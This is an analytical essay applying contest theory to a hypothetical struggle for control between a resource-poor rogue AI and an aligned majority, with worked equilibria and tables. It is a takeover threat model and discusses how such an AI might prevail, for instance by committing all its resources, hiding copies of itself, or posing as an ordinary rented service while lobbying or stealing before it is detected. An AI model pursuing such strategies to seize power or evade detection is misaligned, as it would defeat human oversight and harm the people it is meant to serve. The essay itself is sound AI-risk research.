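# Unequal stakes and opportunity costs in a contest between a rogue AI and an aligned majority

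## Why might a rogue AI with few resources win more than its share?

A rogue AI is an AI system, or a group of systems acting as one, that nobody controls and that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Writers on AI risk often imagine one overpowering a world that has nothing comparable to oppose it. A rogue AI could also start with a small share of the world's computers, money and machinery, and face an aligned majority, meaning the people and institutions, and the AI systems acting for them, that together hold most resources. The majority would be far richer, but it would also have to keep people fed, safe and content, while the rogue AI might put nearly everything it had into a struggle for control. How much this would make up for the rogue AI's smaller resources is partly a question for contest theory, the branch of economics that studies rivals who spend resources they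 cannot get back to try to win something.

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Paul Christiano, 2019) considers a case in which unaligned AI holds 1% of the world's resources and humans hold 99%. Humans might then hope to keep 99% of the influence over the long-run future. Christiano based the argument that they should on a theorem from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*.

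Suppose 100 equal players compete for shares of a prize. The shares are never negative and always add up to one. The rules are symmetric, so two players who swapped actions would swap shares. An unknown fact about the world may affect which actions work best. One player is the rogue AI, and the other 99 form a coalition. Each of the 99 learns the rogue's policy, meaning the probability with which it picks each action, and draws its own action from the same probabilities. All 100 players are then in the same position, so each expects a hundredth of the prize whatever the unknown fact turns out to be, and the coalition expects 99%. In general, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players can secure at least that fraction of the prize; here k is 100. The 99 do not need to coordinate, because each copies the rogue separately.

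To copy the rogue AI's strategy, the coalition has to know what the rogue AI is doing. Taylor also concedes that the best way to gain resources depends on facts such as where one is, so the rogue AI's moves may not work for the coalition. Symmetry alone does not make influence proportional to size either. In another of Taylor's games, only the players who choose the most popular action get anything, and a majority whose members all take the same randomly chosen action wins nearly the whole prize.

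Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption applies the idea from the game to the world. Under this assumption, a group of humans can gain as much lasting influence as an unaligned AI of similar size by copying its strategy. Christiano proposed it as a premise for the sake of argument and listed many ways it could fail. For example, people are fragile, so an AI could make threats against them that they could not make in return.

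A rogue AI might win more than its share of influence over the distant future by spending a larger fraction of its resources on it than humans do, even without threats or superior cunning. To copy the AI's strategy in full, humans would have to commit the same fraction, but they want other things too. Christiano acknowledges that if the AI spends everything it has on that influence and humans spend a tenth of what they have, the AI may end up with about 10% of it.

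The arithmetic is easy to check. Let the world's resources be T = 100 units, equal to one year's world output, of which the rogue AI has r = 1 and the majority M = 99. The rogue's effort, the resources it puts into the struggle and not into production or consumption, is x = 1. The majority's is y = 9.9. If influence follows effort, the rogue AI gets 1/(1 + 9.9), or 9.2%. (The figure falls a little short of ten times the original 1% because it is the odds that improve tenfold, from 1 to 99 to 1 to 9.9.)

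Even a tenth may overestimate what the majority would spend. *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* (Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2026) puts world military spending in 2023 at roughly 2.3% of world output. If the majority put that fraction of its resources into the struggle, it would spend about 2.3 units, and the rogue AI's figure would rise to around 30%. But peacetime budgets are a poor guide to what a frightened world would spend.

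Christiano regards the advantage as a one-time gain. Wei Dai, a frequent critic of his proposals, replied in the comments on Christiano's post that even a one-time gain could mean losing much of the universe's potential value if people, on reflection, would wish they had given the long term more weight. Giving the long term only a tenth might then be a mistake, and an AI system that faithfully respected its users' short-term wishes would repeat it.

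### The contest model

Dividing one side's effort by the total is the simplest version of a model that economists use widely. Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, defines a contest by its contenders, the efforts they make, the cost of those efforts, a prize, and a contest success function, which is the formula that turns both sides' efforts into chances of winning. For the rogue AI the formula is

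x^m / (x^m + y^m)

and the majority has the remaining chance. Economists first applied it to firms and lobbies competing for political favours. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, pointed out that battles, election campaigns, strikes and lawsuits have the same structure. The breadth is useful here, because a rogue AI's effort might consist of cyberattacks or of something as dull as lobbying and buying chips.

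The exponent m, called decisiveness, measures how strongly a lead in effort turns into a lead in the chance of winning. When m is below 1, each extra unit of effort adds less to the chance of winning than the one before. When m is above 1, each extra unit at first adds more than the one before, and as m grows without limit, the side that makes the larger effort becomes certain to win. The rogue AI uses its single unit throughout this table.

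| Majority's effort | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 (everything) | 9.1% | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 9.9 (a tenth) | 24.1% | 9.2% | 1.0% |

At m = 2, a majority that uses a tenth of its resources does as well as one that uses everything at m = 1. So the result depends on decisiveness about as much as on how hard each side tries. Skaperdas and Vaidya mostly set m = 1 for simplicity, and they note that economists usually keep it at 1 or below so that the models have well-behaved solutions. These choices are made for convenience and aren't evidence about how decisive a struggle with an AI would be.

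When m = 1 and both sides spend the same fraction of what they have, the fraction cancels out of the formula. The rogue AI's chance of winning then equals its resource share, 1%, whether each side commits a tenth or everything. Any departure from this baseline must come from a difference in the fractions. Economists expect such a difference. Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, in *The Paradox of Power*, describe how poorer contenders often improve their position relative to richer ones because they have reason to spend a larger fraction of their resources on the fight.

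The baseline also assumes that a unit of effort counts equally on both sides. Skaperdas and Vaidya allow one side's effort to carry more weight, for instance because it has better technology. If each unit of the rogue AI's effort counted double, its 9.2% would become 16.8%. The running example omits this weighting to isolate the effect of commitment.

A more awkward assumption is that only the ratio of the efforts matters. This means that a side that makes no effort loses everything to an opponent who makes any, which Hirshleifer thought unrealistic for many conflicts. He proposed an alternative in which the outcome depends on the difference between the two efforts, and expected it to fit better where there are refuges, where information is poor and where the winner gets tired or distracted. A small rogue AI that hides copies of itself around the world seems to fit that description fairly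 well. With the constant Hirshleifer used in his examples (0.04), its chance of winning would be 1.9% against 99 units of effort and 41% against 9.9.

Those two numbers deserve little weight because, as Corchón observes, the difference formula's results change with the units used to measure effort. The ratio formula does not have this problem, which is a fair reason to keep it for the running example. But its chance of winning matches resource share only at m = 1, and the two can differ under other reasonable formulas.

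The examples so far have taken each side's effort as given, but the theory is mainly useful for explaining why each side would choose that effort. It does this by finding an equilibrium, which is a pair of efforts where neither side can gain by changing only its own. Suppose two evenly matched rivals each value the prize at 100 units, with m = 1. In equilibrium, each spends 25 units and has an even chance of winning, for an expected net gain of 25. If one rival raised its spending to 30, its chance of winning would rise to 54.5%, but its expected net gain would fall to 24.5. If it cut its spending to 20, its expected net gain would fall to 24.4. Both would do better if neither fought, but under the ratio formula that truce cannot last, because even the smallest effort wins the whole prize against an opponent who makes none.

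### Why the majority might spend only a tenth

That calculation depended only on what the prize was worth and what effort cost, not on either side's wealth. The rogue AI in the running example has only 1 unit, so it could not spend 25 however much it wanted to. Three differences between the sides therefore matter: how much they value the prize, what effort costs them, and how much they have to spend. These are easy to confuse because each can produce the same efforts and the same 9.2%.

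The majority may want the prize less than the rogue AI does. A side's valuation, or stake, is the most of its own resources it would give up to win rather than lose. In the running example, V_r is the rogue AI's valuation and V_M is the majority's. People who care mainly about the next few decades might give up little for control of the far future, while an AI whose aims all concern the far future might give up nearly anything.

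A rogue AI might also win more than its share because the majority loses more by fighting, even if both want the prize equally. A side's opportunity cost is what it gives up by moving one unit of resources from its best other use into the contest. A data centre that the majority turns over to defence stops serving hospitals and processing payrolls. If the rogue AI has no comparable use for its machines, it gives up very little by diverting them.

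The majority may instead have no more resources to commit. Each side has a resource limit, the most it can put into the contest however much it wants to win. The rogue AI's limit is 1 unit. The majority has 99 units, but its limit is lower if some of them must go to keeping people alive.

Valuation and opportunity cost are the hardest pair to tell apart. *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (2026) gives them separate terms in a player's payoff, which is the player's valuation times its share of total effort, minus its unit cost times its own effort. Yet Corchón shows that only the ratio of unit cost to valuation affects what a player does. A rogue AI that values victory at 200 units and has a unit cost of 1 will behave exactly like one that values victory at 100 and has a unit cost of one half, so an observer who saw only the efforts could not tell which it was. The equivalence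 holds only if unit cost is constant, and the majority's probably would not be, since the first resources it diverted might come out of luxuries and later ones out of food and electricity.

How the majority would respond to alarm depends on which explanation is right. If people spend a tenth because they do not care much, one frightening incident could raise the figure a lot. If each further unit costs more than the last, the same incident would raise it less. A majority already at its limit could not raise it at all, at least until it found ways to feed and house people with less. Christiano's example is compatible with all three explanations.

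### A chance of everything or a share of it

Hirshleifer and Corchón both allow the output of the contest success function to be read either as the probability that one side takes the whole prize or as the fraction of the prize that each side gets. On the first reading, the rogue AI in Christiano's example has a 9.2% chance of total control. On the second, it is certain to end up with 9.2% of the world's resources, and the majority keeps the rest. Taylor's theorem doesn't determine which reading to use, because the 99% it guarantees is an expected share, and a 1% chance that the rogue AI takes everything would satisfy it.

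An AI that values resources in strict proportion to their amount would value the two outcomes equally, but people are likely to see them very differently. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models bargaining between humans and AI with payoffs of this sort. The AI's output rises linearly with its share of resources, provided it no longer needs human labour, while the human payoff flattens out as the human share grows. The human payoff is 1 − e^(−sh), where h is the human share and s is how productive resources are in human hands, set at 1 for the world before AI.

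In the running example, losing a 9.2% share would lower the human payoff by 5.6% at the old level of productivity, but by only 0.4% if AI had made resources five times as productive. A 9.2% chance of losing everything lowers the expected payoff by 9.2% in either case, which in the richer world is more than twenty times as bad as losing the share. Mohseni picked the payoff curve for ease of computation and did not estimate it from data, so the exact multiple means little. It is safer to conclude that risking everything is worse than losing the share, since that requires only that people get less out of each extra unit of resources the more they already have.

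What people think they could lose therefore affects how hard the majority would fight. On a curve like Mohseni's, people would have little reason to give up much of their income if they expected to lose only a slice of a very rich world, but they would have a strong reason if they thought they risked losing all of it. An AI that valued resources linearly would make the same effort in both cases against a given level of resistance.

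## What happens when one side values the prize more than the other?

Suppose both sides have all the resources they want to spend and effort costs them the same, so they differ only in their valuations. At m = 1, the rogue AI's expected gain is its valuation times its chance of winning, minus its effort:

V_r · x/(x + y) − x

The majority's expected gain is V_M · y/(x + y) − y. The rogue AI does better by spending more for as long as an extra unit of effort adds more than one unit to the first term. It stops where the two are equal:

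V_r · y/(x + y)² = 1

The majority stops where V_M · x/(x + y)² = 1. Dividing one condition by the other gives x/y = V_r/V_M, so efforts are in proportion to valuations. Putting that ratio back into either condition gives the equilibrium:

x = V_r² V_M/(V_r + V_M)²

y = V_r V_M²/(V_r + V_M)²

The rogue AI's chance of winning, x/(x + y), is then V_r/(V_r + V_M). The table lists this chance for a few valuations, in the same units as before.

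| V_r | V_M | Rogue AI's effort | Majority's effort | Rogue AI's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 91% |
| 1 | 10 | 0.08 | 0.83 | 9% |
| 2 | 10 | 0.28 | 1.39 | 17% |
| 1 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.91 | 5% |

These formulas don't include either side's wealth. In the first row, a rogue AI with 1% of the world's resources is a ten-to-one favourite because it values winning ten times as much as the majority does. It values victory at more than it owns, but it only has to spend 0.83 units, which is within its resources. At much higher stakes, its limited resources would reduce its chance of winning.

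Wealth can still matter indirectly, because a side's valuation is measured by how much of its own resources it would give up, and a rich side can give up more. In the first row, the majority would give up only about 1% of its resources to keep control of the world, which is hard to believe of people who understood the danger. The second row is close to Christiano's example. If the rogue AI would give up all its resources and the majority a tenth of its own (V_r = 1, V_M = 9.9), the rogue AI's chance is again 9.2%. But the two sides together now spend less than 1% of world output, since each spends far less on a chance of victory than it would give up for certain victory.

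In this model, both sides spend the same fraction of their valuations, 8.3% in each of the first two rows. The side that values the prize more therefore spends more only in proportion to its higher valuation. Baik (2004), in *Two-Player Asymmetric Contests with Ratio-Form Contest Success Functions*, proved that the fractions are also equal in a wider family of contests, and that they never exceed either side's chance of winning.

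### Raising the stakes for one side

Each of the last two rows of the table doubles one side's valuation from the second row. Doubling the valuation of the underdog, here the rogue AI, raises both sides' efforts. Doubling the favourite's valuation raises the favourite's effort but cuts the underdog's.

This happens because the two sides respond differently to each other's effort. If the majority's effort is y, the rogue AI's best effort is √(V_r · y) − y, which rises until y reaches a quarter of V_r and then falls. With V_r = 1, that turning point is 0.25. The majority's effort is already 0.83, so any further increase leads the rogue AI to reduce its own. The majority's turning point is 2.5, far above the rogue AI's effort of 0.08, so if the rogue AI tries harder, the majority does too. Baik found the same pattern for more general effort functions in *Effort levels in contests with two asymmetric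 players*. As one player values the prize more, the opponent's effort rises until the contest is even, then falls.

For a majority that is already the favourite, greater alarm among its own people would therefore discourage the rogue AI. Raising the rogue AI's stake would make the fight more expensive for everyone. A threat to destroy a defeated rogue AI might do exactly that, because the AI would then have more to lose. In the table, doubling V_r takes total effort from 0.91 to 1.67 and nearly doubles the rogue AI's chance. (The threat might also deter it from starting a contest in the first place, but the model begins with the contest already under way.)

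### When the greater effort always wins

For other values of m, efforts stay in proportion to valuations but the odds become (V_r/V_M)^m. At m = 0.5, a side that values the prize a tenth as much as its opponent still has a 24% chance. Above m = 1 its position gets worse quickly, and eventually it would do better to spend nothing. Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues (2013), in *Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking*, a survey of contests between unlike players, show that neither side's chance can then exceed 1/m in an equilibrium with fixed efforts. Together with the odds, this gives a condition for such an equilibrium to exist:

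m ≤ 1 + (V_low/V_high)^m

V_low and V_high are the smaller and larger valuations. For evenly matched sides, m can be as high as 2, but when one side values the prize ten times as much as the other, the limit is about 1.08. Above that limit, the side that values the prize less would quit, the other would cut its effort to almost nothing, and the first would then have reason to return. The 91% and 9% figures for such unequal sides therefore depend heavily on the convenient choice of m = 1.

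At the other extreme is the all-pay auction, in which the larger effort always wins and neither side recovers its effort. *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers* (Hillman and Riley, 1989) studied political influence when contenders value the prize differently. *The all-pay auction with complete information* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1996) set out the equilibrium that Hillman and Riley found. Both sides choose their efforts at random, because an opponent who could predict an effort would either slightly exceed it or make none. The high-valuing side is equally likely to pick any amount between zero and V_low. The low-valuing side makes no effort with probability 1 − V_low/V_high, and otherwise picks from the same range.

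If one side values the prize at 10 units and the other at 1, the low-valuing side sits out nine times in ten. When it competes, it wins half the time, so its overall chance of winning is V_low/(2V_high), or 5%. Its expected effort is V_low²/(2V_high), or 0.05 units, while its opponent's is V_low/2, or 0.5 units. The high-valuing side has no reason to exert more than 1 unit of effort, because the low-valuing side will never exert more than the prize is worth to it.

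Greater decisiveness therefore favours whichever side values the prize more, and at ten to one it also reduces total expected effort, from 0.91 units at m = 1 to 0.55. When the sides are evenly matched, it instead raises total expected effort from half the value of the prize to all of it. Hillman and Riley offered the discouragement of the side with less at stake as an explanation of why so few groups lobby, and why they spend so little relative to what is at stake. By the same reasoning, low effort in a struggle with a rogue AI would be poor evidence that the stakes were low.

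These results do not require infinite decisiveness. *Incomplete Information and Rent Dissipation in Deterministic Contests* (Kirkegaard, 2010) cites a proof by Alcalde and Dahm that the ratio formula has an equilibrium with the same expected efforts whenever m is at least 2.

A more serious problem is that each side is assumed to know exactly how much the other wants to win. Kirkegaard's own model drops that assumption. Each contestant has a private valuation somewhere between zero and an upper limit, and the stronger contestant has the higher limit. If the two start out even and one becomes slightly stronger, both put in more effort on average, whereas with full information neither does. This reversal occurs however small the uncertainty is, as long as every valuation in the range remains possible. When one contestant is overwhelmingly stronger, the two models again give the same result,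 and the weaker one's expected effort shrinks towards zero. Nobody would know a rogue AI's valuation precisely, so I would trust the discouragement effect only where the stakes are very unequal.

Private information also removes the random choices. Amann and Leininger (1996) proved in *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Incomplete Information* that the all-pay auction with private valuations has a single equilibrium, in which each side's valuation determines its effort. In one of their examples, the side that tends to value the prize less makes no effort if its valuation is below three-eighths of the maximum, which happens 14% of the time. An observer who doesn't know the valuation might think that side stays out at random.

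### What a valuation measures

These models can compare how much an AI and people value victory without comparing their happiness, because only the ratio between the value a side places on winning and what it gives up by spending a unit of resources affects behaviour. Suppose victory is worth W to the rogue AI on whatever scale it uses to rank outcomes, and it loses k on the same scale for each unit of resources it spends. Its valuation of victory in units of resources is then W/k.

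Multiplying the AI's scale by a million would multiply both W and k by a million and leave V_r unchanged. A machine that felt nothing could still have a high valuation, as long as it made consistent trade-offs. Valuations help predict who will fight harder, but whose victory would be better is a separate moral question.

### Greater strength against stronger motivation

A side that values the prize less can make up for it by fighting more effectively. Baik's model multiplies one side's effort by a strength factor, σ. If σ applies to the rogue AI and extra effort brings no diminishing returns, the two sides' efforts are still proportional to their valuations, V_r for the rogue AI and V_M for the majority. The rogue AI's odds of winning become σ · V_r/V_M, so the two sides are equally likely to win when σ = V_M/V_r.

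In the second row of the table, the majority values victory ten times as much as the rogue AI does. If each unit of the rogue AI's effort counted as much as five of the majority's, its chance of winning would rise from 9% to 33%, and the majority would still be the favourite. At a factor of ten the contest would be even, and both sides would put in about three times as much effort as before (0.25 units for the rogue AI and 2.5 for the majority). At a factor of a hundred the rogue AI would have a 91% chance, and both efforts would return to their original levels. Baik found that efforts peak when the contest is even, so the two sides would put in the most effort if better technology on one side roughly offset greater determination on the other.

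This exchange rate depends on treating strength as a multiplier. Dari-Mattiacci and colleagues instead give each side its own exponent in the contest success function. The side with the larger exponent then spends a larger fraction of its valuation, which never happens in Baik's version. Its chance of winning may go up or down. Strength also no longer offsets motivation at a fixed rate, because with unequal exponents the rate changes with the units used to measure effort.

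The survey also covers prizes that the winner can sell to the loser, in which case differences in motivation stop mattering. Suppose V_r = 1 and V_M = 10, and both sides expect that a victorious rogue AI would sell control back for 3 units. Winning would earn the rogue AI 3 units and save the majority from paying 3, so both fight as if the prize were worth 3. Each spends 0.75 units and has an even chance of winning. This model might fit an AI that seized a power grid for ransom well, but it probably would not fit a contest for control of the whole world, because the loser would have little means of enforcing the sale.

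### Who gives up first

Biologists use the war of attrition to model struggles that end when one side can no longer bear the losses of continuing. Both sides keep incurring losses until one gives up and the other takes the prize. The winner's losses stop when the loser gives up, whereas in an all-pay auction the winner loses its entire bid.

In *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) analysed fights between animals over a territory worth more to one of them. When both animals know which of them values it more, two patterns of behaviour are stable. In the "common-sense" pattern, the animal with more to gain persists and its rival retreats at once, while in the "paradoxical" pattern the roles are reversed. With stakes of 10 and 1, the paradoxical pattern survives a common-sense challenger only if the low-stakes animal is prepared to accept a loss of more than 9.5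 for a prize worth 1. They also showed that a population that initially ignored the difference in stakes would evolve towards the common-sense pattern.

Rivals can also lose value at different rates while they fight, a case Parker and Rubenstein considered in *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts*. An animal should persist if its ratio of prize value to rate of loss is higher than its rival's, and otherwise retreat. The ratio is how long the animal could fight before its losses exceeded the value of the prize. A rogue AI that valued victory at 1 unit and lost 0.01 units a month could hold out for 100 months. A majority that valued victory at 10 units and lost 1 unit a month, perhaps by keeping much of its computing offline, could hold out for 10 months. The rogue AI would therefore win outright, even though it valued victory only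 a tenth as much as the majority did.

Parker and Rubenstein reached a single answer by assuming that animals occasionally fight when they should retreat. These mistakes test empty threats, which natural selection then removes. A struggle with a rogue AI might happen only once, with no earlier generations in which selection could remove them, so the argument applies imperfectly.

The prediction also weakens when each side knows only its own valuation of the prize. Nalebuff and Riley (1985), in *Asymmetric Equilibria in the War of Attrition*, found a continuum of equilibria under this condition, including some in which one of two otherwise identical groups nearly always wins because everyone expects it to. Only one equilibrium remains if there is some chance that a contestant will never give in. People might easily believe that an AI with fixed aims may never give in, and this belief would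 probably help the AI because they would have less reason to wait for it to yield.

### A majority with many members

All of these models treat the majority as a single decision-maker, but its members would share the benefit of stopping the rogue AI, and each would prefer that someone else act. *Multiple-Player War of Attrition with Asymmetric Private Values* (Li, 2023) studies waiting games in which one player's action benefits everyone. Caring more is a disadvantage in these games because the players who value the benefit most act soonest. A player whom the others believe to care a lot acts sooner still, since they wait longer for it to act. In very large groups whose members have equal costs and patience, the fraction of the benefit lost to delay approaches the cost of acting divided by the highest value that any member could place on the benefit. If the cost is half that value, everyone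 loses about half the benefit by waiting.

Free riding within the majority can reverse the result of the basic contest. The majority's valuation of 10 might be the total for 100 members who each value victory at 0.1, while the rogue AI's valuation is 1. A member who considers only its own benefit stops adding effort where 0.1 · x/(x + y)² = 1, with x as the rogue AI's effort and y as the whole group's. The group therefore fights as if its valuation were 0.1, and the rogue AI's chance of winning rises from 9% to 91%. Taxation and military alliances are ways to make members contribute to what they all want, and giving the majority a single valuation V_M is reasonable only to the extent that they work.

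## What happens when fighting costs one side more lost production?

So far, we have assumed that both sides give up the same amount for each unit of effort. Economists drop that assumption in "guns versus butter" models, where each side divides its resources between producing goods and fighting, and the fighting determines who gets the goods. The more productive side then gives up more goods for each unit of effort, and it can end up with less than its rival.

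Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, set out a simple version. A unit of resources yields a_r units of goods in the rogue AI's hands and a_M in the majority's. If the rogue AI spends x of its r units on the contest and the majority spends y of its M, together they produce

B = a_r(r − x) + a_M(M − y)

At m = 1, the rogue AI can expect x/(x + y) of these goods and the majority the rest. An extra unit of effort raises the rogue AI's share by y/(x + y)². It also means a_r fewer goods, but the rogue AI would have received only its share of those. It does best where the gain equals the loss:

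B · y/(x + y)² = a_r · x/(x + y)

The majority's condition is B · x/(x + y)² = a_M · y/(x + y). Dividing one by the other gives y/x = (a_r/a_M) · (x/y), which rearranges to

x/y = √(a_M/a_r)

With equal productivity, the case Hirshleifer studied, both sides fight equally hard even if one is richer, provided that neither reaches its resource limit.

Suppose the rogue AI has grown to hold half the world's resources, so that each side has 50 units, and that the majority is four times as productive (a_r = 1, a_M = 4). The rogue AI then puts 41.7 units into fighting, the majority puts in 20.8, and the rogue AI takes two thirds of the output. If each side could keep what it made, the majority would have 200 units of goods and the rogue AI 50. Instead, they produce 125 in total, and the rogue AI gets 83. With equal productivity (a_M = 1), each would have received 25. More than three quarters of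 the gain from the majority's higher productivity therefore goes to the rogue AI.

The rogue AI fights only twice as hard as the majority, despite a fourfold gap in productivity, because the two sides are fighting over the goods themselves. The side with the larger share loses more when output falls, so it holds back a little. It would have no such reason to hold back if the prize had a fixed size, such as control of the distant future. If both sides valued that prize equally, the rogue AI would fight four times as hard as the majority and win 80% of the time.

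Decisiveness matters less here than it did when the sides differed in their valuations. The ratio of efforts is (a_M/a_r)^(1/(m+1)), so greater decisiveness brings the two efforts closer together but makes any remaining difference affect the outcome more. In the example, the rogue AI's share is 61% at m = 0.5 and 72% at m = 2. But a more decisive contest wastes more, since fighting uses up a fraction m/(m + 1) of what the two sides could have produced.

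### A rogue AI with only one unit

These results hold only if neither side runs out of resources. Against a majority four times as productive, a rogue AI would need at least 44 of the world's 100 units for the square-root formula to apply. Even at equal productivity, it would need 25. The rogue AI in the running example has only 1 unit, so it spends that instead of the 66 given by the formula.

Once the rogue AI produces nothing, the only goods to fight over are the majority's. The majority chooses y to make

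y/(1 + y) · a_M(99 − y)

as large as possible. Its productivity multiplies the whole expression, so it has no effect on the best choice, which is √(rT) − r, or 9 units. The rogue AI gets 10% of the output whether the majority is four times as productive or forty. A more productive majority loses more goods with each unit it diverts, but it also has more goods to defend, and the two effects cancel.

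They would not cancel if the prize were fixed. Suppose both sides value victory at 100 units of goods, however much the majority can produce. With a_M = 1, the majority would again spend 9 units and leave the rogue AI a 10% chance. With a_M = 4, it would spend 4 units, and the rogue AI's chance would double to 20%. So if what the majority might lose doesn't grow with its output, its opportunity costs become a greater danger to it as it grows more productive.

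If a rogue AI has no other use for its resources, a_r is zero. As a_r falls to zero, the square root grows without limit, so a rogue AI of any size puts all its resources into fighting. But a rogue AI with 1% of the world's resources does this even when they have other uses. When it spends 1 unit against the majority's 9, its last bit of effort wins goods at a rate of 8.1 · a_M per unit. If it produced instead, it would keep only a tenth of what it made, so it would hold resources back only if a unit yielded more than 81 times as much in its hands as in the majority's.

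That threshold falls if the rogue AI can keep its own output safe. Chowdhury and Topolyan (2025), in *The attack-and-defense conflict with the gun-and-butter dilemma*, study a contest in which only the defender's goods are at stake and the attacker always keeps what it makes. An attacker with few resources still puts all of them into the fight, as they suggest bandits and ransomware gangs do, while the defender keeps producing. In the running example, the efforts are again 1 and 9. The rogue AI would now hold back some resources for production if it were a little over eight times as productive as the majority, because it would no longer lose nine tenths of its output.

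Low opportunity cost therefore explains very little of why a rogue AI this small fights hard. It would fight just as hard if it had many good uses for its machines, because the majority's wealth is so much larger than anything it could make for itself. Opportunity cost would matter more for a rogue AI that already held a quarter or a third of the world.

The rogue AI also doesn't need to be able to contest all of the majority's output. *Output Insecurity and Ownership Disputes as Barriers to Technology Diffusion* (Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2022) assumes that some fraction of each side's output is secure and that the sides contest only the rest. Its formulas imply that, at equal productivity, a rogue AI with 1 unit would commit all of it to fighting as long as it could contest at least 4% of output. If half of output were secure, the majority would spend 6.1 units on fighting, and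 the rogue AI would end up with about 7% of all goods instead of 10%.

### Productivity that also helps in a fight

Camacho and colleagues distinguish two kinds of technology, with disputes over the export of American technology to China in mind. Sector-specific technology, such as better ways to grow wheat, improves only the production of consumer goods, while general-purpose technology, such as better chip design, makes each unit of resources go further in both production and fighting. Both kinds increase the production a side loses by fighting, but only general-purpose technology also makes that side better at fighting.

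A general-purpose advantage does not raise the opportunity cost of fighting power. If the majority is four times as good at everything, it still gives up one unit of goods for each unit of fighting power. As long as neither side reaches the limit of its resources, the two would build equal fighting power and split the output evenly. If the majority were four times as good only at producing goods, its share would fall to a third.

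In the running example, a majority four times as good at both producing and fighting has the equivalent of 396 units. It would divert only 4.7 of its 99 real units to the fight, where they would count as 18.9, and the rogue AI's share would drop from 10% to 5%. If the rogue AI had the fourfold advantage instead, its share would rise to about 20%.

Much of what an advanced economy is good at looks general-purpose in this sense. The same computers can route freight or detect intruders in a network, and an engineer can design tractors or drones. Orchards and nursing homes are harder to convert. The claim that productivity is a handicap applies to the majority only to the extent that its advantage lies in assets that are hard to convert.

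Camacho and colleagues also consider what happens when the less advanced side gets better civilian technology. Its opportunity cost of fighting rises, so it fights less, and its rival always gains. The improving side can lose, however, because its rival fights harder for the larger prize, so it might refuse the technology even as a gift. This suggests that giving a fairly large rogue AI profitable things to do could make it fight less. The approach would probably fail with a small one. If it held 1% of resources, a modest rise in what its machines could earn would not change its effort at all.

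### More productive or richer

A majority might be both more productive per unit than a rogue AI and far richer. In the simple model, when neither side is at its limit, higher productivity reduces the majority's share and greater wealth has no effect on it. Garfinkel and Skaperdas attribute the wealth result to the assumptions that neither side minds risk and that one side's contribution to output does not make the other's more valuable. If either assumption is dropped, the richer side makes the larger effort and gets the larger share.

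*The Distribution of Income in the Presence of Appropriative Activities* (Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 1997) develops a more general model of this kind, in which various improvements in a side's useful productivity reduce its share of income, but a larger initial endowment increases it. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights* (Skaperdas, 1992) had reached the related conclusion that a side's power falls as the market value of its productive resources rises, other things being equal. So in these models, a majority with 99 times the rogue AI's resources gains a real advantage from the size of its endowment, even where its productivity weakens its position.

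In their 2026 survey, Skaperdas and Vaidya still present the inverse relation between productivity and reward as one of the main lessons of conflict economics, and they derive it for a broad class of production functions. They call it a tendency rather than a rule because a side that takes more may still be the better producer overall. The relation depends on how much an extra unit of input would produce at equilibrium, which can differ greatly from the average.

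Skaperdas and Vaidya offer historical evidence. Knights and lords lived better than the peasants who fed them, and people sometimes left useful inventions unused for centuries. The Romans had the water mill by the first century AD, but it did not come into general use until the eleventh. Skaperdas and Vaidya connect such delays to a model by Gonzalez in which people turn down superior technology, even when it is free, because it would weaken them against rivals. These examples fit the theory, but they would fit others too. Knights may have prospered because they had horses and years of training rather than because they would have made poor farmers.

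### Insiders and outsiders

Rich countries have usually conquered poor ones, even though low productivity can be an advantage in conflict. Cruz and Torrens (2019) try to explain why in *The paradox of power revisited*. In their model, the members of each group fight over how to divide the group's resources but cooperate to fight other groups. Unproductive members have the advantage inside a group because they give up less production when they make weapons. In conflicts between groups, the more productive group has the advantage because it can mobilise resources against outsiders more easily.

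If everyone recognised a rogue AI as an enemy, the aligned majority would resemble the productive group. It could tax its members and pool the proceeds, and a rich economy can pay for a given defence with a smaller fraction of its income. A rogue AI that had seized a few data centres and declared its intentions would be like a poor country attacking a rich one.

A rogue AI might not fight openly. It could run on rented machines, earn money from customers who took it for an ordinary service, and lobby or steal on the side. It would then be competing for a share of an economy it belonged to, which is much closer to conflict inside a group. Firms and governments would still be competing with one another, and each would have its own reasons not to take people off productive work. In the model of Cruz and Torrens, the majority's advantage comes from cooperating against outsiders, so the majority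 would not have that advantage while it mistook the AI for a member.

So the majority could probably resemble either case, depending on whether it had detected the rogue AI and agreed on what it was. Detection could move the contest from a setting where productivity is a handicap to one where it helps. A majority with many members would still have to overcome the free riding that weakens it.

Cruz and Torrens add that groups whose members differ more in productivity may have an advantage. One plausible reason is that such a group can leave the fighting to members who lose little production by fighting. A majority of billions of people and machines has many ways to do this, so a single figure for its productivity is misleading.

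### Luxuries first and food last

The majority's opportunity cost would also rise as it diverted more resources to fighting, since it would give up advertising and yachts long before fertiliser and clean water. Garfinkel and Skaperdas concede that a rising marginal cost may be more reasonable than the constant one in their basic contest.

If the majority's opportunity cost per unit rises as it diverts more units to fighting, the case that productivity handicaps it is weaker, at least for the first few units. The majority's units might be four times as productive as the rogue AI's on average, while its least productive tenth were no more productive than the rogue AI's. If the majority needed to divert only 9 of its 99 units, it could take them all from that tenth and lose no more production per unit than the rogue AI.

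Suppose the cost of diverting another unit is inversely proportional to what is left for people to consume. Once the majority has diverted half its resources to the contest, the next unit costs twice as much as the first did, and once it has diverted nine tenths, the next unit costs ten times as much. The table compares this rising cost with a constant cost when the rogue AI spends its single unit. The table gives the value of victory as a multiple of the first diverted unit's cost.

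| Worth of victory | Majority's effort, constant cost | Rogue AI's chance | Majority's effort, rising cost | Rogue AI's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.0 | 10.0% | 8.6 | 10.5% |
| 1,000 | 30.6 | 3.2% | 26.1 | 3.7% |
| 10,000 | 99.0 | 1.0% | 61.0 | 1.6% |

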